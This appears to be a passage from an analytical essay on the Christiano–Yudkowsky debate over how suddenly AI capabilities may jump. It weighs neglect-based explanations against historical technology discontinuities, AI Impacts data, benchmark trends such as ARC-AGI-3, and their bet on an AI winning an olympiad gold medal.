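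Kosoy saw the same problem with startups. Small companies sometimes succeed where large ones failed, even though the large ones had the money and a strong incentive to try. A defender would presumably say that the startup was the only company working on its particular problem. She asked why neglect should be judged for that problem alone and not for software in general, or for something in between.

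The same question arises with the Wright brothers. When they began, few people were trying to build aeroplanes, but flight as a whole was less neglected because others were working on balloons and airships.

Moving the field's boundary also changes whether there was a jump. The Wrights' first powered aeroplane stayed up for less than a minute, which was a breakthrough for aeroplanes but unremarkable beside an airship. A defender can therefore consistently say either that aeroplanes had little effort and a jump, or that flight as a whole had more effort and no jump. The account goes wrong only if the defender measures effort in the narrow field and performance in the broad one. This happens in Kosoy's story, where the jump is in AI but the defender counts only the people working on Technology X.

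A defender who says that Technology X was neglected protects the rate claim but gives up the AI forecast, because they admit that a field can attract enormous sums and still contain a neglected area from which very powerful AI emerges. Yudkowsky said of EfficientZero that if a big gain was possible because nobody had worked hard on the problem for two years, then the research that leads to AGI might also be something that few people had worked on for two years.

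Christiano does not use the excuse himself. He agreed with Yudkowsky that his view depends on powerful AI coming out of crowded, mainstream research. When Yudkowsky asked what would seriously challenge his view before then, Christiano named big AI applications that came from clever insights in uncrowded areas, though he wanted numbers for "big" and "uncrowded". For example, he said he would be really surprised if the EfficientZero paper turned out to be crucial for making robots work. So by his own account, Technology X would count heavily against his forecast. The charge of relabelling is more serious for smaller jumps, such as Go and protein structure prediction, where he or another defender might still appeal to neglect.

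### Counting the startups that failed

One commenter replied to Kosoy that we should judge startups as a group, including the failures. If the group returned 100 per cent while the rest of the economy returned 5 per cent, investors would be missing something big, and Christiano's model would be wrong. If the group returned 10 per cent, the successes would look like an ordinary reward for taking risks.

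This is a good test of whether people neglect valuable problems, but a poor test of whether progress is smooth. Suppose investors put $1 million into each of 100 startups. Ninety-nine become worthless and the last ends up worth $110 million. The investors have earned 10 per cent overall, but one company has grown 110-fold. Kosoy gave a similar answer. Many people had plausibly tried and failed to build an aeroplane before the Wrights, and many have tried and failed to build AGI, but that does not rule out a small group succeeding. She pointed out that progress can be smooth in expectation and still be abrupt when it comes.

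Christiano was not sure that startups had much to do with his argument, but he offered to consider particular ones that had made rapid progress towards a technological goal. He said that such startups looked rare to him and accounted for a very small share of technological progress. Yudkowsky thought the software industry of 1980 to 2000 already contradicted Christiano, because small teams had beaten big corporations, though he thought this had become much rarer since and blamed regulation. Neither offered a count of such cases.

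The commenter who wanted to judge all startups also thought it matters what a startup is trying to build. A handful of people can make a hit video game, but a self-driving car company has to raise billions for engineers and hardware. Raising that much money usually gives outsiders some warning. Even so, the commenter had some sympathy for the view that the first transformative AI will look more like a surprise hit from a tiny studio.

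Another commenter thought startups were too small to be a useful comparison, because a project that could rival the rest of the world would have to be worth trillions of dollars, and at the time no startup had reached even one trillion in under a decade. Kosoy distrusted this use of economic data. She said that if it were physically possible for the Large Hadron Collider to destroy the world, its low cost would not rule that out. Christiano replied that he was predicting smooth improvement in what AI systems can do, and had not claimed that the danger would grow gradually.

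### Which average?

The commenter who compared startups with the world economy thought field boundaries were no problem for Christiano, since progress is jumpier in narrower fields and the jumps average out in broader ones. Kosoy found this helpful, but asked how we should take the average. She said the Manhattan Project might be a rather small jump when averaged over all the subfields of military technology, even though the subfield that jumped had an outsized impact.

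Suppose a field has 100 parts that normally improve by 5 per cent a year. One year, a single part improves a hundredfold and the rest improve as usual. If all the parts count equally, the whole field improves by 9.9 per cent, which is a jump of less than a year. If the part that jumped counts for half the total, the field improves about tenfold, a jump of nearly 47 years. (Both figures use a geometric average.)

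Anyone who chooses the weights after the jump can get either answer. A defender can count all the parts equally, while a critic can give half the weight to the part now getting the attention. Fixing the weights beforehand prevents this, but it does not fully answer Kosoy, because if a few inventions have most of the impact, people who choose the weights in advance may give almost no weight to the part that turns out to matter most.

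### Boundaries around tasks

Christiano's reply to Technology X was that a technology few people work on rarely overtakes the best existing one quickly at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. This reply is more useful than the others because it defines a field by the task people want done, so a new method doesn't count as a separate field. Transformative AI would presumably be better than earlier systems at science and at making money, and plenty of people were already working on AI for both. A sudden leap at either would therefore count against the rate claim, no matter how few people had worked on Technology X.

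Kosoy considered drawing the boundary around AI for science, since researchers were already applying AI to protein structure, knot theory and quantum chemistry. But she objected that this didn't explain why the boundary should go there. Spending partly answers her objection, because it shows which tasks people cared about before anyone knew which method would succeed. It is less helpful when a machine does something nobody had thought of as a task.

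Setting a task boundary also lets us estimate how common such leaps are. In reply to a commenter who had asked about algorithms, Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10 per cent of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. An example of a big jump is replacing a simple sorting method with merge sort, so that sorting time no longer grows with the square of the list's length. Christiano thought that even small research communities usually find a decent algorithm quickly and then improve it slowly, and the commenter largely agreed.

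Christiano thought cars had also replaced horses gradually, after many bad cars, though he admitted he did not know the history well. Another commenter objected that people had paid little attention to the bad cars until good ones suddenly took over. The commenter added that jumps can be rare and still matter most if a few new technologies have most of the impact. An investor in horses in the late nineteenth century could have made almost the same argument as Christiano and still been surprised by the car. Historians could check how sudden the change was from the share of journeys made by car each year.

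### Lakatos's test

In *Science as Successful Prediction*, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1970) proposed a way to tell good revisions of a theory from bad ones after a surprise. He thought Popper had been wrong to judge theories one at a time. Scientists tend to keep a central idea and change the assumptions around it when a prediction fails, so Lakatos judged the whole series of revised theories. He called a series progressive if each revision predicts something new and unexpected and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. The worst revisions remove a contradiction only by changing what the words mean.

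The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes an example Lakatos took from geometry. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a flat-faced solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician can protect the formula by deciding that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron. If he does this with every counterexample, the formula will apply only to the solids that obey it. Someone who calls a field neglected whenever AI performance in it jumps protects the neglect explanation in the same way.

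"The field lacked engineering" could be either kind of revision. Protein structure prediction had hundreds of researchers when AlphaFold arrived, so a defender who had been measuring neglect by headcount would need another measure. Lakatos's standard allows this if the new measure leads to predictions that headcount did not, and it could lead to at least two. First, academic fields with many researchers but no professional engineers should jump more often when a well-engineered team enters than equally large fields that already had several such teams. Second, progress in protein structure prediction should become more gradual once several well-engineered teams are competing.

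A defender of the neglect explanation could test it now against old records, since Lakatos counted claims about the past as predictions. Researchers could list academic fields from the 1990s, write down which ones had full-time engineers, and only then look up which ones jumped.

If the defender says only that the field lacked whatever DeepMind brought to it, that claim implies nothing about other fields, because they might lack something different. AlphaFold 2 is already some evidence against the engineering version, because the larger gain came when DeepMind's engineers were no longer new to the field. A defender could reply that a field counts as crowded only if it has five such teams. That is still a prediction, but it stops being one if the defender raises the number every time a field jumps.

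Evidence could have counted against Christiano's revised account of EfficientZero. He guessed, without checking, that DeepMind cared little about learning from very little play, but he said how his view would change if he was mistaken. Had DeepMind made a serious effort and failed, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making big progress. Barnes then asked a friend at DeepMind, who said that people there had tried the method before they were focusing on learning from little play. It had not helped, and they seem to have ignored it for a while. This is second-hand and only one case, but it supported Christiano's guess.

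Lakatos thought scientists should not drop a theory at its first failure. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades, although Mercury's orbit did not fit it, until Einstein offered something better. Applying his test can also lead people to reject a theory too early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his disciples argued in 1974, with his encouragement, that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ were degenerating. In 1987, researchers reported large differences in scores between generations of the same families, which heredity could not explain. So even if every defence of the neglect explanation so far had come after the event, that would be a reason to distrust the explanation but would not show that it was false.

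### How much is one jump worth?

Suppose researchers fix a rule for neglect before they know which fields jumped, and the rule labels 300 of 1,000 fields neglected. Suppose also that, if the neglect explanation is right, 20 per cent of neglected fields and 5 per cent of crowded ones jump over some period. Then 60 neglected fields and 35 crowded ones would jump, so neglected fields would account for 63 per cent of the jumps. If neglect made no difference, they would account for only 30 per cent.

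A jump in a neglected field therefore favours the explanation by 63 to 30, or about 2.1 to one. A jump in a crowded field counts against it by 70 to 37, or about 1.9 to one. These percentages are invented, like those in earlier sections, but the calculation suits cases such as Go, which people discuss because they jumped. It assumes only that people would have discussed a jump in a crowded field just as readily.

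The evidence is weaker if defenders can relabel a jump after it happens. In the table's middle row, they relabel as neglect half of the jumps that the fixed rule puts in crowded fields. In the last row, they can find some kind of neglect behind 90 per cent of jumps, whether or not the explanation is true.

| How fields get their labels | Jumps labelled neglected if the explanation is right | Jumps labelled neglected if neglect is irrelevant | What a "neglected" label is worth |
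|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 63% | 30% | 2.1 to 1 |
| Half of crowded jumps relabelled | 82% | 65% | 1.3 to 1 |
| Chosen afterwards | 90% | 90% | Nothing |

In the middle row, relabelling makes defenders less likely to admit that a jump came from a crowded field, but by the same proportion whether or not the neglect explanation is right. Such an admission therefore still counts 1.9 to one against the explanation.

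Computer Go had roughly 30 to 40 people working on it and protein structure prediction had perhaps 200, so any headcount threshold between those numbers makes Go neglected and protein structure prediction crowded. With the invented percentages, the evidence from the two jumps then nearly cancels out, leaving a ratio of 1.1 to one in favour of the neglect explanation. If a defender counts engineers instead, both fields are labelled neglected and the ratio rises to 4.4 to one.

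But the higher figure assumes that the new rule still labels only 30 per cent of fields neglected. Hardly any academic field has professional engineers, so the true share might be closer to 90 per cent. Neglected fields would then account for 97 per cent of jumps if the explanation is right and 90 per cent if neglect is irrelevant, so each jump in a neglected field would favour the explanation by only 1.08 to one. The two jumps together would favour it by less than 1.2 to one, while a single jump in a crowded field would count against it by 3.7 to one. Loosening the definition of neglect to fit more jumps therefore reduces the support that each one gives the explanation.

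### The fields nobody discusses

This calculation requires the share of all fields that the rule labels neglected, which researchers can't get from a list of jumps. If that share were 63 per cent instead of 30, finding 63 per cent of jumps in neglected fields would be no evidence for the explanation. To estimate the share, researchers have to include the fields that never jumped. In the example, 240 of the 300 neglected fields never jump, and they are much less likely than Go to come up in an argument about AI.

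The most useful cases are neglected fields that received an effort surge and did not jump. Suppose that 50 of the 300 neglected fields received a surge. If 40 of those 50 jumped, along with 20 of the other 250, then a surge raised the chance of a jump from 8 per cent to 80 per cent. If only 10 of the 50 jumped, along with 50 of the others, the chance was 20 per cent with or without a surge. Both cases produce 60 jumps, so a count of jumps in neglected fields does not distinguish them. Anyone who looked only at surges that were followed by jumps would find a rich newcomer behind every one in both cases.

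Crowded fields that received a surge are missing too. If a company multiplied the effort in a crowded field tenfold and the field jumped, the surge may have been enough without any earlier neglect. If surges cause jumps equally often in crowded and neglected fields, defenders of the neglect explanation should attribute the jumps to sudden spending instead. Neglect and surges are hard to separate in practice because multiplying the effort in a small field costs a company far less than doing so in a large one.

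Failed surges are hard to find because a company that puts a strong team on a problem and makes ordinary progress has little reason to announce it. DeepMind's early attempt at the method behind EfficientZero came up in the debate only because Barnes had a friend there. Startups are easier to study because their investors' accounts include the failures. For AI, researchers could list each task when a large laboratory starts work on it, then follow every task on the list.

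### Is Yudkowsky's view any easier to refute?

Christiano had a matching complaint about Yudkowsky: someone who expects surprises but doesn't say where can count each one in his favour and ignore the long stretches in which nothing odd happens. Yudkowsky acknowledged part of the difficulty, saying he found it hard to name events in advance because he thought the future was mostly not very predictable.

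The argument over EfficientZero shows how this can happen. Yudkowsky offered it as a refutation of Christiano's view when he thought the gain was between tenfold and a hundredfold, but later accepted that a fourfold gain did not challenge that view. Christiano argued that because a big gain would have counted against him, an ordinary one should count in his favour. Yudkowsky broadly agreed and told him, "you win a Bayes point". Both said the point was small, and they had still not settled the exact size of the gain.

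Christiano proposed a way to collect such points more systematically. Yudkowsky would name five events, each of which he gave a 20 per cent chance and Christiano gave only 5 per cent. If none of them happened, the result would favour Christiano by about 2.4 to one. If exactly one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Evidence can therefore count against even a view that expects surprises everywhere, if its holder gives probabilities.

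Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might not disagree about the near future. He expected business as usual until the world suddenly started to end, and Christiano expected smooth growth throughout, so both would extrapolate the same trends in the near term. A slow takeoff would refute Yudkowsky's view, so it is falsifiable, but on this account the decisive evidence would arrive too late to be of much use.

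It also makes it harder for Yudkowsky to use history as evidence. Christiano asked why a new idea should have something like a 50 per cent chance of upending progress towards transformative AI, but less than a 10 per cent chance of doing the same to machine translation. Yudkowsky should be willing to bet on surprises in translation if they are common across technology. But if AGI is a special case, AlphaGo and the Wright brothers are weak evidence about it either way.

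Yudkowsky countered that the abilities people care about jump, and that gradualists then point to some underlying quantity that rose smoothly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. They then expect everyone to believe that the important abilities will be smooth too, he said. This is a fair criticism of anyone who picks the smooth quantity after the event. Christiano replied that he was willing to forecast whatever Yudkowsky preferred, including revenue, jobs and scores on existing tests. They eventually found that their probabilities clearly differed on whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad.

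## Do jumps become rarer where more effort goes in?

Go and protein structure prediction came into the argument because AI performance jumped in both, so they can't show how often jumps happen. Testing whether jumps become rarer with more effort requires a count of jumps across many technologies, with some record of how much work went into each. The best-known count, from AI Impacts, includes no measure of effort.

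### Thirty-eight trends

According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of sudden technological change, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and offering a bounty. The researchers looked for data on the promising ones and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. Because they were looking for jumps, their results are at best a loose upper bound on how often technologies jump in general.

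Twenty of the 38 trends had at least one jump of ten years or more. The researchers found 88 such jumps but judged only 20 of them robust. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the German Paris Gun of 1918, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

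In the average AI Impacts trend, large robust jumps made up 1.4 per cent of new data points but 14 per cent of total progress, or 16 per cent on a logarithmic scale. These figures measure something different from Christiano's guess that big jumps account for about 10 per cent of progress. AI Impacts chose trends that looked jumpy, which raises its figure, and left out jumps of less than a century of progress, which lowers it. Christiano was guessing about problems people care about, while the 38 trends include quantities such as the greatest height a projectile has reached. His definition of a big jump also depended on how many people work in a field, whereas AI Impacts used the same thresholds for every trend.

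Other researchers have doubted that jumps in performance exist. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) reviews the earlier literature and concludes that nobody had demonstrated a statistically reliable one, because performance tends to improve exponentially over the long run. AI Impacts doesn't really answer this doubt, because its researchers judged robustness by eye. But a curve can fit a century of data well even if the data include a sudden step. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) examines 29 capabilities and finds that 49 of 63 episodes of substantial advance lasted only one observed year. Most of those advances would be far too small for AI Impacts to count as jumps, so progress can be uneven from year to year without many jumps.

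AI Impacts also left out most of the quantities that nobody cares about. Its researchers expected these to jump often and for boring reasons, and gave the number of live fish in Times Square as an example. Leaving them out was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the most neglected cases from the sample and relied on an assumption close to the rate claim.

### Features and purposes

The study comes closest to evidence about neglect when it compares kinds of metric. AI Impacts calls a metric a feature if it measures something good that isn't the main point of the work, such as the size of a ship. Cotton cleaned per worker per day is closer to the main point of a cotton gin, so it counts as a measure of performance. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the 22 other trends averaged 0.7.

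Christiano would expect jumps to become rarer where more effort goes in, since he thinks features nobody is optimising change rapidly. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but for years it failed to carry cargo and passengers at a profit, which was what shipowners wanted. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it carried a small payload and could hardly hit anything smaller than a city. It is easier to make a leap in one feature if you are willing to give up others.

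However, two subjects account for at least 37 of the 88 jumps. Two trends in the size of Royal Navy ships had 17 in total, and four trends in the height of structures had at least 20, with towers such as the Eiffel Tower counted in more than one. The share of trends with any jump is less sensitive to this concentration, and the gap is smaller but still large. Thirteen of the 16 product features had a jump, compared with 7 of the 22 other metrics.

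Being a feature is also a poor guide to how much effort something gets. Rich clients have competed for centuries to put up the tallest building, which is hard to call neglect. The study's eight trends in technical features, such as the energy of particle accelerators, averaged only one jump each. If jumps came mainly from working on something other than the main goal, technical features should have had about as many jumps as product features.

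The researchers said they had not answered whether jumps are less likely when more effort goes into a trend. They could hardly have done so with their data, because the average trend had only about one large robust jump per thousand years. At that rate, 38 trends followed for fifty years each would produce about two jumps, and splitting the trends by effort might leave just one in each group.

### Has anyone tested it since?

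No later study seems to have measured effort across many fields and then counted the jumps. Researchers have nevertheless used the rate claim as if it were established. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that large jumps are rare "in highly optimized domains", citing Grace and her colleagues. It reasons that heavy effort splits research into many subproblems. If these depend on each other, suddenly solving one does little for overall performance because the others still limit it. The paper says this argument assumes only that significant effort is going in.

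It seems to assume more than that, because bottlenecks can also produce jumps. If nine parts of a machine are ready and the tenth doesn't work, fixing the tenth brings the benefit of all ten at once. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) models a technology as a set of components that affect one another. In the model, the number of bottlenecks determines whether costs fall steadily or stay flat for long periods between occasional large changes. Two fields with the same budget could therefore progress very differently.

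The closest statistical test, which predates the completed AI Impacts study, is *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* by Sood, James and colleagues (2012). They followed 25 technologies in six markets, including car batteries and display monitors. They recorded the best product on sale each year, counted any improvement as a step, and modelled the size of the steps and the length of the waits between them. Their model predicted the last five years of data better than exponential or S-shaped curves, at least by absolute error. When the models used only past performance, even a forecast of no progress for five years beat the smooth curves.

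Sood and colleagues had no data on research spending, but three of their variables might stand in for it, and the results conflict. Technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps, as the rate claim predicts, but the waits were longer, whereas small steps in a crowded field should come quickly. Sood and colleagues suggested that rival technologies divide a limited supply of money and researchers. If so, more rivals could mean less effort on each technology. Newer technologies took larger and more frequent steps, which they expected partly because research spending and the number of researchers had grown. If that is the reason, the result counts against the rate claim. But technologies that entered a market later than their rivals took smaller steps, which would support the claim if, as one theory in the paper holds, later entrants attract more people and money.

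The paper also mentions reverse causation. One of its reviewers suggested that more firms might enter a market because its technology is easy to improve. This suggestion is similar to Kosoy's objection to Christiano.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and judged whether each had jumped, mostly from its Wikipedia entry. He found big jumps in 12, or 24 per cent. In a reply to a comment, he divided the list into broad and narrow fields and found big jumps in 24 per cent of each, which implies 5 of 21 broad fields and 7 of 29 narrow ones.

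Sempere noted that broad fields might attract more talent and money. If they do, the extra effort did not visibly change how often big jumps happened. But a broad field also contains more technologies that could jump, which might offset any reduction in jumps from the extra effort, and with so few cases even a twofold difference could easily go unnoticed.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) offers a bigger sample. It covers 1,757 technologies and uses the number of patents in each as a rough measure of research effort. This number explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in how fast the technologies improved. The result is about speed rather than jumps, but it is relevant to the earlier worry that small fields might look jumpy only because they improve slowly. It suggests that this is a smaller problem than it might have been, although the improvement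 rates were themselves estimated from patents, not measured from performance.

More attempts do not necessarily make progress steady, either. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) uses nine datasets in which people submitted successive solutions to problems, ordered by submission rather than date. Most waiting times were short, but a few were extremely long. This resembles the heavy-tailed version of the model described earlier, in which extra effort makes jumps rarer, but only slowly.

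### Bombs, aeroplanes and superconductors

AI Impacts credits ten events with robust jumps of more than a century's progress. Three of them are hard to explain by neglect, each for a different reason.

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They also followed an enormous increase in effort, the Manhattan Project, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But that increase can't explain the whole jump. To make 7,000 years of progress in the project's roughly three years, explosives research would have had to go about 2,300 times as fast as before. If progress rises with the square root of effort, that requires about 5.4 million times as much effort. The project spent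 nearly $8 billion a year, so the world would previously have to have been spending only about $1,400 a year on explosives research.

The rest of the gain came from new physics. Nobody knew about nuclear fission until 1938, and no amount of money would have made a chemical explosive thousands of times stronger. So low effort before the war explains the jump poorly, which counts against the case claim. A defender could define the field as fission weapons alone, but nobody could have worked on those much earlier.

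Nuclear weapons are also relevant to the AI forecast. Physicists realised that a bomb might be possible at a time when governments already had good reason to spend billions on one. Heavy spending just after a discovery can turn a new idea into a much stronger technology before anyone has built the intermediate versions, so it doesn't guarantee smooth progress.

A commenter on Sempere's essay estimated that an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, when the largest AI projects cost about $100 million. Spending on computing for AI was then growing fast enough to close that ten-thousandfold gap in slightly under four years. A trillion dollars is now only about 110 times the $9 billion that OpenAI was on course to spend on research compute in 2025, but if that spending kept growing as fast as it had since 2024, it would take eight years to reach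 a trillion. These figures measure growth in spending rather than in performance, and one company's growth in one year is a weak basis for a trend. Still, a field can attract much more effort and also become easier to push ahead of trend, if its spending starts to grow more slowly.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight counts against the claim that jumps become rarer where more effort goes in. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts counts this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean. Neither ships nor aircraft were neglected. Governments had just spent four years building warplanes, and several crews were competing for a newspaper's prize.

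Aeroplanes produced the jump because their speed did not count towards the transatlantic record until they could fly more than 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed the fastest liners reached in 1909, so it would have been about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the Atlantic. Aircraft kept getting faster while their range improved, and the record reflected all of this progress at once when an aeroplane first made the crossing.

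Someone who followed the range and speed of aircraft could have predicted the jump, so Christiano could correctly say that the underlying progress was gradual. The rate claim can therefore fail for the task people care about even when it holds for the quantities engineers are improving. The intercontinental missile is a clearer example. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to coast across the Atlantic, so the first one able to do so had to be much faster than any aircraft.

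The superconductor jump came from a scientific surprise. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and the record for that temperature had been rising by about 0.4 kelvin a year. Physicists understood the standard theory, published in 1957, to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature. A year later a related material, yttrium barium copper oxide, reached over 90 kelvin, which AI Impacts counts as a jump of 140 years at the earlier rate. Afterwards the record rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year.

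A defender of the neglect explanation could reasonably say that few people had been looking for superconductivity in ceramics. If so, that was because the best available theory gave them little reason to look there. More money for superconductivity research might have paid for more experiments on the same metals and alloys. The case claim is at its most plausible here, but the example counts against the AI forecast, because well-funded researchers can share a mistaken belief about what is possible.

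The order of the discoveries fits Christiano's view better. The 1986 material was close to what people already had, and the big improvement came only after others knew about it. As Christiano says, new methods often start out unimpressive. But this gave about a year's warning, and anyone planning around the old trend would have needed to recognise the first ceramic as the start of a new trend.

### Is frontier AI smooth?

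AI research now receives billions of dollars a year, so its recent progress is a more direct test of the AI forecast than ships or pyramids. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on many benchmark tests into one number. Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, using data up to September 2026, puts the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

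The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and about 150 in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's newest model. Even if no other model had come out between GPT-5 and Astra, the 17-point gain in thirteen months would have been only a month or two ahead of the recent trend.

There is no ten-year jump here, but one was hardly possible. At 15 points a year, a company would have to raise the record by more than 150 points at once, and the whole distance from GPT-4 to Astra is about 41 points. Even if OpenAI had released Astra the day after GPT-4, the jump would have equaled less than three years of progress at the current rate. AI Impacts' method would not have recorded it, although it would have been an extraordinary advance.

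A threshold of one year's progress would be more informative for AI. The index has been smooth by that standard, which is some evidence for the AI forecast, but not strong evidence, because the index averages many benchmarks and averages are smoother than their parts.

### Is a new benchmark neglected by definition?

Scores on single benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules an AI system has to work out for itself, and humans can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. On 24 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

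AI Impacts' formula can't be applied to the first of these gains, because it needs at least two earlier points to define a trend. If we extend the gain from March to July in a straight line, Astra's result came about three months early. If we extend it on a logarithmic scale, the result came nearly three weeks late, because the earlier sixtyfold rise in four months was faster than the later doubling in six weeks. Few people would call a rise from almost nothing to nearly two thirds in six months smooth, but there was no established trend for the scores to depart from.

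The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7 per cent comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation also reports 99.9 per cent on a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The two scores, measured on the same day, differ by 37 points, which is more than the gain from July to September.

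A defender might explain the rise by saying that nobody can work on a benchmark before it exists. If each benchmark counts as its own field, every new one starts out neglected, and any early jump automatically supports the neglect explanation. This is Kosoy's Technology X problem again. The puzzles test whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task, an ability AI companies had been working on for years. If we define the field as work on that ability, the jump happened in a crowded field.

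Effort aimed at a particular test seems to matter. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that a benchmark's age is one of the best predictors of whether the top models have become hard to tell apart on it. The paper attributes this to developers repeatedly optimising models against the same test. Keeping the test questions private made no consistent difference once age was taken into account.

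Two other effects would make new benchmarks look jumpier than old ones even if effort made no difference, so this doesn't establish that progress becomes smoother as a benchmark gets more attention. A benchmark on which the best model already scores 95 per cent has only five points left to gain, so it can't have a large jump however little work people do on it. Designers also tend to build new tests around things that current models do badly, so scores start near zero and have plenty of room to rise.

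Bursts are common. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected data on 3,765 language and vision benchmarks. They found that a large fraction quickly came close to saturation, that many never came into wide use, and that gains were prone to "unforeseen bursts". The unpopular benchmarks could help test the rate claim. If attention to the test itself makes progress smoother, popular benchmarks should have fewer bursts than unpopular ones of the same age and difficulty.

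Some benchmarks also have a threshold, like the range of an aeroplane. Suppose a puzzle requires twenty correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 77 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle about once in 200 attempts. At 94 per cent it will succeed about 29 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent about two thirds of the time. The numbers are invented to illustrate how steady improvement in one ability can produce an abrupt rise in a score. Neglect would be the wrong explanation for such a rise, because more effort on single moves would only have made it come sooner.

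### Jumps and changes of slope

The speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 is a change of slope. By September 2026, almost two and a half years later, the index was a little over two years ahead of the old trend. At that pace, it would get ten years ahead in about eleven years without ever making a jump.

AI Impacts mostly treats jumps and changes of slope separately. After one surprising data point, its researchers keep using the old trend, but after two in a row they usually start a new trend at the third. Progress in a technology can therefore speed up greatly without producing many jumps. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars and about 164 afterwards, yet they show no ten-year jump against a single straight line through all the records.

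Jumps often coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress, though. By the researchers' quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. They hadn't checked this carefully. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign of faster progress to come, as it was for superconductors. If a newcomer had simply used up a backlog of easy ideas, we would expect progress to slow down after the jump instead.

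Whether a change of slope counts against the AI forecast depends on what the forecaster meant by "smooth". Christiano expects growth to speed up even in his slow takeoff, so a 90 per cent speed-up in an index of AI capabilities is easy to reconcile with his view. It would count against the argument that a field this large must keep to its existing trend.

It also fits Kosoy's account, in which a new idea seldom causes a leap but makes progress faster afterwards. Rising investment could produce the same speed-up without any new idea, so the index alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If returns were as low as Erdil and colleagues found for Stockfish, a 90 per cent speed-up would require about five times as much effort, even before allowing for further gains becoming harder to achieve.

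For people who want warning of very powerful AI, a change of slope may be nearly as troublesome as a jump, because it is hard to notice early. In April 2025, a year after the speed-up began, the index would have been only about seven points above the old trend, less than the difference between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimate of the speed-up used data up to December 2025, about twenty months after the speed-up began.

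## What did the bet on the mathematics olympiad show?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Contestants get six problems, each worth seven points, and 4.5 hours on each of two days. About 8 per cent of them win gold. The bet on an AI winning gold came from an exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano in November 2021. Yudkowsky raised the neglect explanation before anybody knew the result, whereas in the arguments over Go and protein structure, people appealed to it after the jump.

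### Small models and little money

Yudkowsky thought that theorem-proving programs could improve a great deal if people worked harder on them. He suspected that the field lacked a trick, like the combination of neural networks and search that made AlphaGo possible, and not just money. He said he would not be surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI gold medal in 2024.

Then he asked whether Christiano would count that as a surprise. He could imagine Christiano saying afterwards that the earlier models had only 700 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so of course a model with 70 billion could win, and that "there wasn't a lot of money there".

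Christiano did not take this way out. He answered that making the easy gains and raising spending by a few orders of magnitude could bring huge progress, but he did not expect it to go that far, and he put the chance of a gold medal in 2024 at about 1 per cent. He added that the field was too young to have a trend worth extrapolating, so the forecast tested other parts of his thinking.

His numbers rose over the following days:

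| Event | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2024, first answer | about 1% | no figure |
| Gold by 2024, after a little more thought | about 2% | no figure |
| Gold by the end of 2025 | under 4% | at least 16% |
| Gold in 2022–2025, after looking at old papers | 8% | at least 16% |
| Hardest problem solved in 2022–2025 | 4% | no figure |

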